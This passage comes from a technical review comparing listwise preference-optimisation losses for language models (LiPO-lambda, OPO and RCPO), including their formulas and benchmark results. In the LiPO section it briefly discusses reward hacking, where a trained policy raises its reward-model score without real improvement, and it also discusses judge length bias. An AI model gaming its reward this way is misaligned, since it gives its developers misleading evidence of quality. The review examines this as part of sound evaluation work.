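A pair gets a large weight if the labels are far apart and if the two responses currently hold places with very different discounts. In the example, the weights are:

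| Pair | Difference in gain | Difference in 1/D | Weight | Unweighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ over y₂ | 0.350 | 0.369 | 0.129 | 0.85 |
| y₁ over y₃ | 0.794 | 0.131 | 0.104 | 0.55 |
| y₂ over y₃ | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.222 | 0.44 |

The weight for y₁ over y₂ is 0.129, which equals the DCG lost because the policy ranks these two in the wrong order. The largest weight goes to y₂ over y₃, even though the policy already ranks that pair correctly. These two responses are in first and last place, so swapping them would lower DCG the most.

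This changes how training treats y₂, the response that the policy overrates. The pushes on the three responses are +1.00, −0.22 and −0.78 under all-pairs DPO, and +1.00, +0.04 and −1.04 under the lambda loss, scaled so that y₁ gets the same push. The lambda loss barely pushes y₂ and corrects the order by raising y₁. Once y₁ overtakes y₂, the weight for y₂ over y₃ falls to 0.058 and y₂ gets a downward push.

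Liu and colleagues point out that DPO and PL-DPO treat a list with labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as one with labels 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The lambda loss takes the label values into account. Even if the policy already has the right order, the loss weights the pair of best and worst responses by 0.49 in the first list and by 0.01 in the second, where the order may be little more than noise.

The connection between this loss and DCG is fairly loose. In *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) proved that LambdaRank minimises a well-defined loss, but that this loss is only a coarse upper bound on the shortfall in normalised DCG. LambdaRank's original weights, which LiPO-lambda also uses, scored 50.74 on a large web-search dataset. Combining them with weights from a tighter bound raised the score to 51.21, while the tighter bound alone overfitted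 and scored 50.08.

### Whether a weighted sum of pairs is listwise

Liu and colleagues call the lambda loss listwise because a response's rank depends on every other response in the list. *Learning to Rank Using an Ensemble of Lambda-Gradient Models* (Burges, Svore and colleagues, 2011) had classified LambdaRank as listwise for the same reason. But *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) lists the loss under "pairwise" and describes it as a weighted version of DPO. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) associates LiPO with Plackett-Luce models, which fits one of the seven losses but not the lambda loss.

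The lambda loss is listwise in the sense that it depends on the whole list. In the example, raising y₁ above y₂ cuts the weight for y₂ over y₃ by about three quarters, although the rewards of y₂ and y₃ haven't changed. In all-pairs DPO, the term for y₂ over y₃ doesn't depend on y₁. Classifying the lambda loss as pairwise is also understandable, because the ranks are fixed within each training step and the gradient is then a weighted sum of DPO gradients.

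Of the two factors in the weight, only the difference in discount requires the list. The difference in gain requires just the labels of the two responses, so a developer could use it with isolated pairs. Any advantage of LiPO-lambda over all-pairs DPO could therefore come entirely from the label values, which DPO ignores, rather than from the lists. Liu and colleagues checked this by holding each factor constant in turn. The full weight did best on both of their main tasks, which suggests that both factors contribute.

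### The same lists for every loss

The two main tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in conversations from Anthropic's preference data. For each task, the team fine-tuned T5-large (770 million parameters) and sampled eight responses per prompt. They also trained a reward model, T5-XXL (11 billion parameters), on human comparisons. The reward model compared every pair of responses to a prompt, and each response's label was its average probability of winning. On held-out human comparisons, the reward model's choices matched people's 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for dialogue.

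Eight responses make 28 distinct pairs, and the pairwise losses trained on all of them. All losses used the same learning rate and a β of 0.05. The losses have different scales, but sharing a learning rate is probably not a serious problem because the optimiser (Adafactor) divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. The shared β is more of a concern because the best value may differ between losses.

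The table shows how often each trained policy's response beat the target text in the dataset, according to the reward model and according to a separate judge, PaLM 2-L.

| Loss | Summaries, reward model (%) | Summaries, judge (%) | Dialogue, reward model (%) | Dialogue, judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | 49.4 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 22.0 |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 64.1 | 49.3 | 71.4 | 25.7 |
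| Softmax | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| Pairwise hinge | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| All-pairs DPO | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| PL-DPO | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-lambda | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

The pointwise losses fail badly, probably because the per-prompt constant in the reward cancels only when a loss compares responses. The squared-error loss pulls each implicit reward towards its label. With a β of 0.05, a bad response with a label of 0.1 would have to become about seven times as probable as under the reference model to match that label.

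The softmax loss also does poorly, although it is listwise. It divides each label by the sum of the labels and trains the policy to match these shares. With eight responses, the labels add up to about four, so even a response certain to beat all the others has a target share of only 23%. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss suits sparse labels, such as clicks on search results, better than lists in which every response is plausible. They equate the softmax loss with the approach of Chen and colleagues, whose InfoNCA did well on UltraFeedback. The way a team turns scores into targets may therefore matter as much as the form of the loss.

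PL-DPO has no real lead over all-pairs DPO in any column. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) argues that training on a whole ranking is inherently more efficient, and this result is a problem for that view. The argument is strongest when Plackett-Luce correctly describes how the rankings arise. Here a reward model with an accuracy of about 70% ranked eight samples from the same policy, so many neighbouring responses in the ranking were probably close to ties, but PL-DPO still trains on their exact order.

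### One reward model for labels, checkpoints and scores

The reward model that labelled the training data also scored the results. For each loss, the team kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate according to that model. LiPO-lambda is the only one of the four leading losses that uses the size of the label differences, so it can fit the reward model, including its mistakes, more closely. A higher score from that model is therefore weak evidence of better responses.

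Liu and colleagues added PaLM 2-L as a judge to guard against reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without improving. On dialogue, LiPO-lambda's replies beat the target replies 92.6% of the time when scored by the reward model, but only 47.9% of the time when judged by PaLM 2-L. Some of the improvement that the reward model measured was therefore probably not real.

On summaries, LiPO-lambda leads all-pairs DPO by 2.1 points under the reward model but by only 1.2 under the judge. The judge's 95% intervals overlap, at 65.9 to 68.3 for all-pairs DPO and 67.2 to 69.3 for LiPO-lambda. The paper doesn't report a paired interval for the difference, which would be more informative.

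The result on dialogue looks stronger. LiPO-lambda leads by 3.1 points according to the judge, twice its lead according to the reward model, and the intervals are well apart. But the judge may have favoured long replies. Its prompt included three worked examples of dialogue, and the longer reply wins in all three, even though one of the longer replies keeps repeating a phrase about curry sauce. None of the win rates is corrected for length.

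### What human raters chose

Liu and colleagues also had people compare responses from all-pairs DPO, PL-DPO and LiPO-lambda side by side, without the method names and in random order. For each set, three raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk graded every response from 1 to 5 and picked the best one or chose no preference. The last column is for summaries by a larger, 11-billion-parameter policy.

| Method | Summaries: chosen, grade | Dialogue: chosen, grade | Summaries, larger policy: chosen, grade |
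|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs DPO | 19%, 3.63 | 20%, 3.66 | 25%, 3.86 |
| PL-DPO | 16%, 3.67 | 20%, 3.66 | 19%, 3.81 |
| LiPO-lambda | 40%, 3.80 | 27%, 3.72 | 27%, 3.90 |

The 40% for summaries is the best evidence for LiPO-lambda, because the raters had no connection to the reward model. Fifty raters completed a median of 24.5 tasks each. If the mean was similar, they judged about 400 posts, and a gap of 21 points across that many posts is far too large to be due to chance.

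However, asking raters to choose between three responses probably exaggerates LiPO-lambda's advantage. All-pairs DPO and PL-DPO start from the same model and learn from the same order, so their summaries may often be alike. Raters who prefer that style would then split their votes between two methods, while those who prefer LiPO-lambda's would all vote for one. Together the two DPO methods got 35%, not far below LiPO-lambda's 40%. The grades don't have this problem, and they show a real but modest lead for LiPO-lambda of 0.13 to 0.17 points on the five-point scale.

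With the larger policy, LiPO-lambda's lead over all-pairs DPO fell to two percentage points and 0.04 grade points. A gap that small could easily be due to chance if the number of posts was similar.

### Longer lists, larger models and human rankings

On the Reddit task, only LiPO-lambda kept improving as the lists grew to eight responses, which fits the idea that it makes better use of long lists. However, a longer list also improves the labels, because each label averages a response's chances of beating more of the other responses. LiPO-lambda uses those values directly, while all-pairs DPO and PL-DPO use only the order. A test that took the labels from all eight responses but trained on fewer of them would separate the effect of better labels from that of training on longer lists.

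The larger policy reduced the differences in the automatic scores too. According to the judge, all-pairs DPO, PL-DPO and LiPO-lambda won 82.4%, 82.0% and 83.8% of comparisons on summaries, and 68.8%, 68.8% and 69.8% on dialogue. LiPO-lambda's lead over all-pairs DPO on dialogue was a third of what it had been with the small policy. The larger policy raised all-pairs DPO's score by 15 points on summaries and 24 on dialogue, far more than switching between any of the three leading losses did.

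Zhao and colleagues later tested the lambda loss with Mistral-7B, a newer model, and got mixed results. On AlpacaEval, the lambda loss had a win rate of 86.1% against the SFT model, compared with 82.8% for all-pairs DPO. When a preference model judged responses to held-out prompts, the lambda loss scored 85.1% and all-pairs DPO scored 85.3%.

In a final experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the reward model's labels with human rankings. They took 2,600 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, each with three responses that people had ranked. They converted the ranks into evenly spaced labels of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, which don't reflect how much better one response is than the next. Win rates under the judge were 27.1% for LiPO-lambda, 25.5% for all-pairs DPO and 23.5% for PL-DPO. The paper presents this as further support for LiPO-lambda, but the validation set had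 only 155 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, the three scores correspond to 42, 39.5 and 36.5 wins, so LiPO-lambda led all-pairs DPO by only 2.5 wins.

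## Ordinal Preference Optimization: training directly on a ranking metric

The lambda loss in LiPO uses a ranking metric only to weight pairs of responses. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025) instead uses the metric itself as the training loss. Zhao, Wang and Yin first posted the method in October 2024 as Ordinal Preference Optimization (OPO). The version published at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, repeats the original results and adds new ones.

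OPO had the highest AlpacaEval score on all three models tested. But on the model where it beat DPO trained on one pair per prompt by the most, nearly all of the gain came from training on more responses per prompt, and OPO scored only slightly higher than methods that used the same responses.

### Why the metric has no useful gradient

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) divides the DCG of the policy's ranking by the highest DCG possible for that list, so a perfect ranking scores 1. In the running example, where the policy wrongly puts y₂ above y₁, NDCG is 1.10 / 1.23, or 0.89.

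Like DCG, NDCG changes only when two responses swap places. In the example it stays at 0.89 until y₁ overtakes y₂, so its gradient is zero until then and gradient descent cannot improve it. *NeuralNDCG* (Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski, 2021) replaces the sorting step with a smooth approximation, which OPO adopts.

### A smooth version of sorting

A table of zeros and ones can represent a ranking, with a row for each place and a column for each response. In the example, the row for first place has a 1 under y₂ and zeros elsewhere. Grover, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*, replaced these entries with fractions that change smoothly with the scores. For place i and response j in a list of K, they compute

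a_ij = (K + 1 − 2i) s_j − Σ_m |s_j − s_m|

where s_j is the response's score, here its implicit reward. They divide each a_ij by a temperature τ, take exponentials, and divide by the row's total so that each row sums to one.

With three responses, the multiplier on s_j is 2 for first place, 0 for second and −2 for third. High scores therefore get most of the weight for first place, and low scores get most of the weight for last place. For second place, only the distances to the other scores matter, which favours the middle score. As τ approaches zero, the fractions approach the zeros and ones of the exact ranking.

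But the columns need not sum to one. At a temperature of 1, the column for y₁ sums to about 1.1 and the other two to about 0.9, so the gain of y₁ would count too much. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski correct this with Sinkhorn scaling, which alternately divides the columns and the rows by their totals until every row and column sums to one. The table gives the weights before and after scaling.

| Place | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₁, rescaled | y₂, rescaled | y₃, rescaled |
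|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Third | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

If P_ij are the rescaled weights and G_j the gains, the OPO loss for a prompt is

−(1 / highest DCG) × Σ_i (Σ_j P_ij G_j) / log₂(1 + i)

The inner sum blends the three gains for each place. In the example the blends are 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40, and the smoothed NDCG is 0.87, close to the true value of 0.89. The pushes on the three responses, scaled so that y₁ gets +1.00, are roughly +1.00, −0.04 and −0.96. These are nearly the same as under the lambda loss, which also barely moves y₂.

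The smoothed metric differs more from the true one when the policy ranks the responses correctly. If y₁ and y₂ swapped rewards, the order would be correct and the true NDCG would be 1, but the smoothed NDCG would be only 0.90. Because it rises further only if the rewards move apart, OPO at this temperature keeps widening the reward gaps between responses after their order is correct, much as DPO does.

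With two responses, the OPO loss simplifies to a constant minus a multiple of σ((s₁ − s₂)/τ), where y₁ is the better response. DPO uses −log σ(s₁ − s₂), and the logarithm matters most when the policy strongly favours the worse response. If the worse response's implicit reward is higher by 5, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to s₁ − s₂ is at 99% of its maximum size. At a temperature of 1, the OPO gradient is below 3% of its maximum, which occurs when the two rewards are equal. OPO therefore learns mainly from pairs with similar rewards. This could protect it from wrong labels, but could also leave serious errors uncorrected.

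### Eight responses per prompt

Zhao and colleagues built a dataset called ListUltraFeedback, with about 59,900 training prompts and 1,968 test prompts. For each prompt, they pooled the four UltraFeedback responses with five from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model, and scored all nine with the reward model ArmoRM. Each list contains the two best responses, the two worst, and four of the remaining five chosen at random.

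The experiments used Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B, and the published version adds Llama 3.1 8B. Every method used one pass over the data, the same learning rate and a single random seed. The scores are win rates against the model that preference training started from, which was an SFT model for Qwen and Mistral and the already preference-trained Instruct version for Llama. They are therefore not comparable with AlpacaEval leaderboard win rates, and the paper reports no length-controlled win rates.

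GPT-4 Turbo decided the wins on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, while ArmoRM and a separate preference model decided them for responses to the test prompts. The ArmoRM results are the least independent, because ArmoRM had also labelled the training data.

### One pair against several

The baselines include three versions of DPO that use different pairs from the same lists of eight responses. One trains on only the best and worst responses, another pairs the best response with each of the other seven, and the third uses all 28 pairs. In the main results for Mistral, β was 0.01 for the single-pair version and 0.05 for everything else, because those values worked best. The table therefore gives AlpacaEval win rates at each β tested.

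| Training of Mistral-7B | β = 0.1 (%) | β = 0.05 (%) | β = 0.01 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 64.5 | 68.9 | 74.8 |
| DPO, best against each other one | 78.4 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| DPO, each other one against worst | not reported | 84.6 | not reported |
| DPO, all pairs | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| OPO | 81.1 | 87.5 | 84.5 |

At their best settings, OPO leads single-pair DPO by 12.8 points. Keeping the DPO objective but pairing the best response with each of the other seven gains 11.9 of those points. The new loss therefore adds at most 0.9 points over the best version of DPO in the table.

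The difference in β doesn't explain the large gap. When both use the same β, pairing the best response with each of the others beats using a single pair by 12 to 18 points. OPO's lead over this best-against-each pairing is much less stable. It falls from 2.7 points at a β of 0.1 to 0.9 at 0.05, and at 0.01 OPO trails by 2.2. The single pair did better with each reduction in β and might have improved further below 0.01, the lowest value tried.

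In the first version, Zhao and colleagues concluded that a diverse set of rejected responses matters most, because the model learns little from an obviously bad one. They later added the row comparing the worst response with each of the others, and its result is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. The worst response is the only one rejected in that row, yet the win rate still reaches 84.6%. In the published version, they conclude more cautiously that list size matters more than the number of comparisons.

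Even that may go too far, because the single-pair baseline always uses the two most extreme responses. If a developer instead paired the best response with a random other one, the expected loss would be the same as when pairing it with every other response, as the team notes. Training would be noisier but would need only two responses per prompt. Zhao and colleagues don't report this test. In Chen and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment, using one random partner instead of all the others lowered the AlpacaEval score by only one point. Much of the 12-point gap could therefore come from choosing an extreme pair rather than from using only one pair.

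Other studies disagree about how much the choice of pair matters. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt and got its best results with a rejected response two standard deviations below the average reward. This beat the conventional choice by about three points in length-controlled win rate for Llama 3 8B. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred response and less on the rejected one. The Mistral result doesn't fit this well, because pairing the best response with each of the others did much better than using a single pair, even though both methods use the same preferred response.

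Using more pairs can also fail to help. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), a study of image generators, training on the pair with the widest reward gap among four images beat training on all six pairs. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found no improvement over SFT with 325 pairs from only 65 sonnet-writing prompts.

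The Mistral gap did not appear on Qwen2-0.5B, where the AlpacaEval win rates were 58.0% with a single pair, 58.7% with the best response paired with each of the others, and 57.2% with all pairs. The published results for Llama don't include a single-pair baseline, so the evidence for a large benefit from extra responses comes from one training run per setting on one model.

Answer length may also contribute. On AlpacaEval, the Mistral model trained on single pairs wrote answers 6% longer than the SFT model's. The answers were 32% longer when training paired the best answer with each of the others, and 35% longer with OPO. Without a length-controlled win rate, it is unclear how much of the 12-point gap comes from the judge's preference for longer answers. Length is unlikely to explain the difference between the last two methods, whose answers were almost equally long.

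### OPO's lead and the size of the error

OPO's 0.9-point lead on Mistral equals about seven of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The error of the difference could be smaller because both methods answer the same prompts, but a lead of seven would be statistically significant only if the two models got different verdicts on no more than about a dozen prompts, which seems very unlikely for two separately trained models. The 12-point gap to the single pair equals 96 prompts, far too many to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts.

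The published version adds a baseline, RankNet, whose result gives unintended evidence of the other source of error, variation between training runs. RankNet scored 86.9% on AlpacaEval at a β of 0.05, while all-pairs DPO scored 82.8% at the same β. Standard RankNet with implicit rewards is the same loss as all-pairs DPO, up to a constant factor, and the paper gives no separate formula for RankNet. If the two losses are the same, implementation details or chance moved the score by about four points, more than four times OPO's lead over the version of DPO that pairs the best response with each of the others.

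On Qwen2-0.5B, OPO scored 61.6% on AlpacaEval and SLiC, a pairwise method, scored 61.0%. That difference is about five prompts, which means little. SLiC uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − (s_i − s_j)), which falls to zero once the better response's implicit reward exceeds the worse one's by 1. On MT-Bench, OPO scored 53.4%, below the lambda loss at 55.3% and ApproxNDCG, another smooth version of the metric, at 55.9%. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so these differences also mean little.

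On Qwen, SLiC did almost as well as OPO with far less data. Trained only on the best and worst responses, SLiC won 63.4% of comparisons according to the preference model, while OPO won 61.9% with the same two responses and 64.3% with all eight. With two responses, switching from the DPO loss to SLiC's hinge loss raised the win rate by 2.7 points, about as much as giving all-pairs DPO eight responses instead of two. So the choice of objective did matter on the small model, but the gain came from a pairwise objective.

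The results on Llama 3.1 8B are similarly close. OPO led the lambda loss by 61.3% to 60.4% on AlpacaEval, while all-pairs DPO led OPO by 61.6% to 60.2% on Arena-Hard.

Zhao and colleagues also asked 20 people to compare 15 pairs of responses each. The raters preferred OPO to the SFT model 68% of the time, to DPO 55% and to LiPO 54%. If the 300 comparisons were split equally among the three match-ups, each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the preference for OPO over SFT is clear, but chance could explain the results against DPO and LiPO.

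### A closer approximation gave worse models

Zhao and colleagues found that OPO's win rates tended to fall when they lowered the temperature below 1, which brings the smoothed metric closer to true NDCG. The same happened with ApproxNDCG, which approximates each response's rank instead of the sorting step. These results are evidence against the idea that OPO works because NDCG is the right target, since a loss that follows NDCG more closely should then produce better models.

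The first of their two explanations is that a list often contains several good responses with similar labels, and forcing them into a strict order may make some of them less probable. This is a fair objection to the Plackett-Luce loss, which treats a near-tie like any other difference. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier listwise methods in general. The objection applies less well to NDCG, which changes little when responses with similar labels are swapped. If the top two responses have labels of 0.90 and 0.89, putting them in the wrong order lowers DCG by about 0.005, compared with 0.129 in the running example.

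The paper's other explanation, that the gradient vanishes, is more convincing. For two responses whose implicit rewards differ by 0.3, the slope of σ((s₁ − s₂)/τ) is 0.24 at a temperature of 1, 0.45 at 0.1, and practically zero at 0.01. A sharp approximation has large gradients near ties and almost none elsewhere, so the policy learns almost nothing from most lists.

The formula gives a further reason for caution. The implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, and the smooth sort divides it by τ, so the OPO loss depends on β and τ only through their ratio. Lowering the temperature τ from 1 to 0.2 is therefore the same as raising β fivefold, and the team's separate test of β on Qwen is a second test of temperature. The table compares its results with those of the same test for all-pairs DPO, using the preference model's win rates.

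| β, with τ = 1 | Equivalent τ at β = 0.1 | OPO (%) | All-pairs DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 59.6 | 61.2 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 64.3 | 63.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 58.4 | 56.1 |

When β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, OPO lost 5.8 points and all-pairs DPO, which does not approximate NDCG, lost 7.7. The drop in performance at low temperatures may therefore have little to do with the metric. In both methods, a higher β makes the loss level off after a smaller change in the log-probabilities, so training does less to move the policy away from the reference model.

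The temperature result alone therefore doesn't show that NDCG is the wrong target. In web search, where the aim is a high NDCG, Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski found no temperature between 0.01 and 100 that beat 1, and their loss only matched LambdaRank. But the temperature result undermines the claim that OPO performs well because it optimises NDCG directly, since the version that works best uses a heavily smoothed approximation of NDCG.

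Changing the metric's definition also made little difference. On Qwen, using the labels themselves as gains lowered the preference model's win rate from 64.3% to 63.5%, and three other discounts gave 62.5% to 63.2%. With 1,968 test prompts, the standard error of each figure is about 1.1 points. Leaving out the rescaling step lowered the win rate much more, to 57.3%.

The published version adds a theoretical argument that training on NDCG corrects more misordered pairs than DPO does. The argument assumes that NDCG training changes the log-probability gap between two responses by a smaller but more consistent amount. The proof is incomplete because a small change, even a consistent one, cannot correct a large error. Suppose one method adds 0.1 to the gap on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another adds 1, with a standard deviation of 1. These values satisfy the paper's assumptions.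 For a pair that the reference model has wrong by 1, the first method almost never corrects the order, while the second does so half the time. OPO did correct more pairs in the paper's training runs, but the proof doesn't explain why.

The most direct evidence for NDCG comes from a similar method, DRPO, which uses a different smooth sort. Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, measured NDCG and win rate at successive checkpoints and found that they rose together. However, almost any quantity that improves during training would show such a correlation. On AlpacaEval 2, DRPO had a length-controlled win rate of 26.5%, compared with 25.3% for LiPO. Part of this small lead may not come from NDCG, because DRPO also replaces the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token plus a margin that depends on rank. On a 0.5-billion-parameter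 model, switching back to the implicit reward cut DRPO's win rate from 42.8% to 38.3%, compared with 35.6% for LiPO. Each of these three figures has an error range of three to five points.

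## Ranked Choice Preference Optimization: learning from the best few answers

Ranking five answers in full means deciding which of the two worst is less bad, which may be little more than a guess. Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), which Tang and Feng presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, can learn from the best one or two answers without ranking the others.

With Llama 3 8B, the method's best version had a raw win rate of 53.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.2% for DPO. The length-controlled rates were 42.0% and 41.2%, so nearly all of the gain disappears once AlpacaEval adjusts for answer length.

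### From a choice model to a loss

A choice model gives the probability that a person picks each item in a set. Researchers in economics and marketing use these models to predict which product customers will pick. Tang and Feng turn any such model into a training loss, as DPO does with the Bradley-Terry model. They use the policy's implicit rewards to measure how good each response is, then train the policy to maximize the probability of the observed choices.

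The observed choice can be the better of two responses, the single best of a larger set, or a top-k ranking, which orders the best k responses and leaves the rest unordered. Tang and Feng use two choice models to derive losses for all three kinds of feedback.

One choice model is the multinomial logit, the standard in economics. It gives each response a probability of being chosen proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. The Plackett-Luce model uses the same probabilities for its first choice, so with two responses the loss is the DPO loss. With top-k feedback, the loss is the PL-DPO loss stopped after k choices. If k is two and there are five responses, the policy learns to pick the best of five and then the best of the remaining four, and the order of the last three doesn't affect the loss.

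### A choice model that depends only on order

The other model is a Mallows-type model, named after the statistician Colin Mallows. It assumes that people's rankings scatter around a central ranking and become less likely the further they are from it. Each unit of distance multiplies a ranking's probability by φ, a number between 0 and 1 called the dispersion. When φ is near 0, almost everyone agrees with the central ranking, and when φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely.

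The usual distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. With that distance, no simple formula gives the probability that a person picks a particular item from a set. Feng and Tang's 2022 paper *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* solved this problem with a different distance, the reverse major index. It counts only disagreements between neighbouring items and gives more weight to those near the top.

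Suppose the central ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4 and someone ranks the items 4, 2, 1, 3. Four pairs are in the wrong order, so the usual distance is 4. The reverse major index counts only neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, and this ranking has two such pairs. Putting 4 directly above 2 in the top two places adds 3, and putting 2 directly above 1 adds 2, for a total of 5.

With this distance, the probability that someone picks response y from a set of n is

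P(y) = φ^d / (1 + φ + … + φ^(n−1))

where d is the number of responses in the set that the central ranking puts above y. If φ is 0.5, the three responses in a set have probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14%, however large or small the differences in quality. Under the multinomial logit, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give 67%, 24% and 9%, while rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 give 37%, 33% and 30%.

The models also differ in how removing a response affects the odds between those that remain. Under the multinomial logit, removing the middle response leaves the odds between the best and worst unchanged. In the Mallows example, the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1 because only one rank now separates the two.

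Tang and Feng suggest that relying on order makes the Mallows model robust to noisy feedback and to wrong assumptions about rewards. But a loss that depends only on order has the same problem as NDCG: its gradient is almost always zero. They therefore replace each yes-or-no test of whether two responses are in the wrong order with a sigmoid. For a set of n responses, the losses become

single best: −log φ × [σ(s₂ − s₁) + σ(s₃ − s₁) + … + σ(s_n − s₁)]

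top two: −log φ × [(n − 1) σ(s₂ − s₁) + σ(s₃ − s₂) + … + σ(s_n − s₂)]

where s₁ is the implicit reward of the best response and s₂ that of the runner-up. In the single-best loss, the numbering of the other responses is arbitrary.

After this change, the loss rewards wide gaps, as DPO does, instead of depending on order alone. With two responses, it has the same form as OPO at a temperature of 1, except for the weight on each prompt, so like OPO it does little to correct serious errors.

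### How the dispersion weights each prompt

The factor −log φ gives more weight to prompts on which people agree. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced this weighting for pairs of responses in *MallowsPO*. They contrast 1 + 1, which has one right answer, with a question about the best city to live in. Since nobody has measured the dispersion φ for each prompt, they estimate it from the language model's uncertainty about the next token. Tang and Feng extend this estimate to larger sets of responses.

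The estimate of φ is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, divided by the highest possible entropy. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a prompt with an average entropy of 0.5 gets a weight of 3.2, and one with an average entropy of 1 gets a weight of 2.5. The weights therefore vary much less than the entropies.

This estimate is a poor measure of human disagreement. A language model can be unsure how to word an answer even if everyone would agree on its content. In the RCPO experiments, a single reward model ranked all the responses, so the training labels contain no disagreement between people. The dispersion is better understood as a heuristic that gives more weight to prompts on which the language model is confident.

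### What second place adds

At the start of training, all the implicit rewards are zero. The table gives each loss's push on five responses at that moment, scaled so that the best response gets +1.00.

| Loss | Best | Second | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit, single best | +1.00 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Multinomial logit, top two | +1.00 | +0.69 | −0.56 |
| Mallows, single best | +1.00 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
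| Mallows, top two | +1.00 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The multinomial logit immediately uses the information about second place and pushes the runner-up upward. The Mallows loss treats the runner-up exactly like the three responses below it, as if the labeller had named only the best response. The runner-up's comparison with the best response pushes it down with a weight of four, and its comparisons with the other three push it up with a total weight of three, leaving a net downward weight of one.

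The two Mallows losses diverge slowly, and only as the implicit rewards move apart. In the running example with three responses, where the policy overrates y₂, the pushes on y₂ and y₃ are both −0.50 with single-best feedback, and −0.53 and −0.47 with top-two feedback. Even when two rewards differ by 1, the slope of the sigmoid is 79% of its maximum. For much of training, top-two feedback may therefore add little to what the Mallows method learns from the best response alone.

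Later in training, the gradient is largest for pairs whose implicit rewards are close, which Tang and Feng consider the most informative comparisons. The top-two loss also gives the comparison between the best two responses more weight than the other three comparisons combined.

### The Llama 3 results

Tang and Feng trained three instruction-tuned models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each model generated five responses to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranked them. The pairwise methods trained on the best and worst responses, while the single-best and top-two methods used all five.

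The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, not AlpacaEval's usual GPT-4 Turbo, so the scores are not comparable with those on the leaderboard. The baselines were the standard ones for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard 0.1. Tang and Feng also reported Arena-Hard results with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The table shows the main results for Llama.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini (%) | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini (%) |
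|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| SimPO | 44.2 | 38.8 | 33.5 | 27.2 |
| Mallows, pairs | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Multinomial logit, single best | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Mallows, single best | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 25.4 |
| Multinomial logit, top two | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

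The Mallows top-two method beats DPO by 12.8 points on the raw win rate. It changes both the choice model and the feedback, and both changes contribute to the gain. The Mallows model trained on pairs, with the same responses as DPO, gains 8.5 points, and top-two feedback adds the other 4.3. If top-two feedback is introduced first, it adds 7.5 points and the Mallows model adds 5.3.

With the richer feedback, the policy also trains on five responses per prompt instead of two. Comparing single-best with top-two feedback avoids this difference, because both use the same five responses. Adding the runner-up raised the Mallows method's raw win rate by 1.8 points and lowered the multinomial logit method's by 0.4. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so there is no clear evidence that the ranking itself helped. Most of the apparent benefit of richer feedback could come from training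 on the three extra responses.

Under length control, neither change helps consistently. The Mallows model scores about two points below the multinomial logit with pairwise or single-best feedback, and about two points above it with top-two feedback. Replacing pairs with top-two feedback raises the Mallows model's score by 2.6 points and lowers the multinomial logit's by 1.1. These differences look significant given the published standard errors of about 0.3, but those errors probably leave out most of the sampling error, in which case chance could explain all of the differences.

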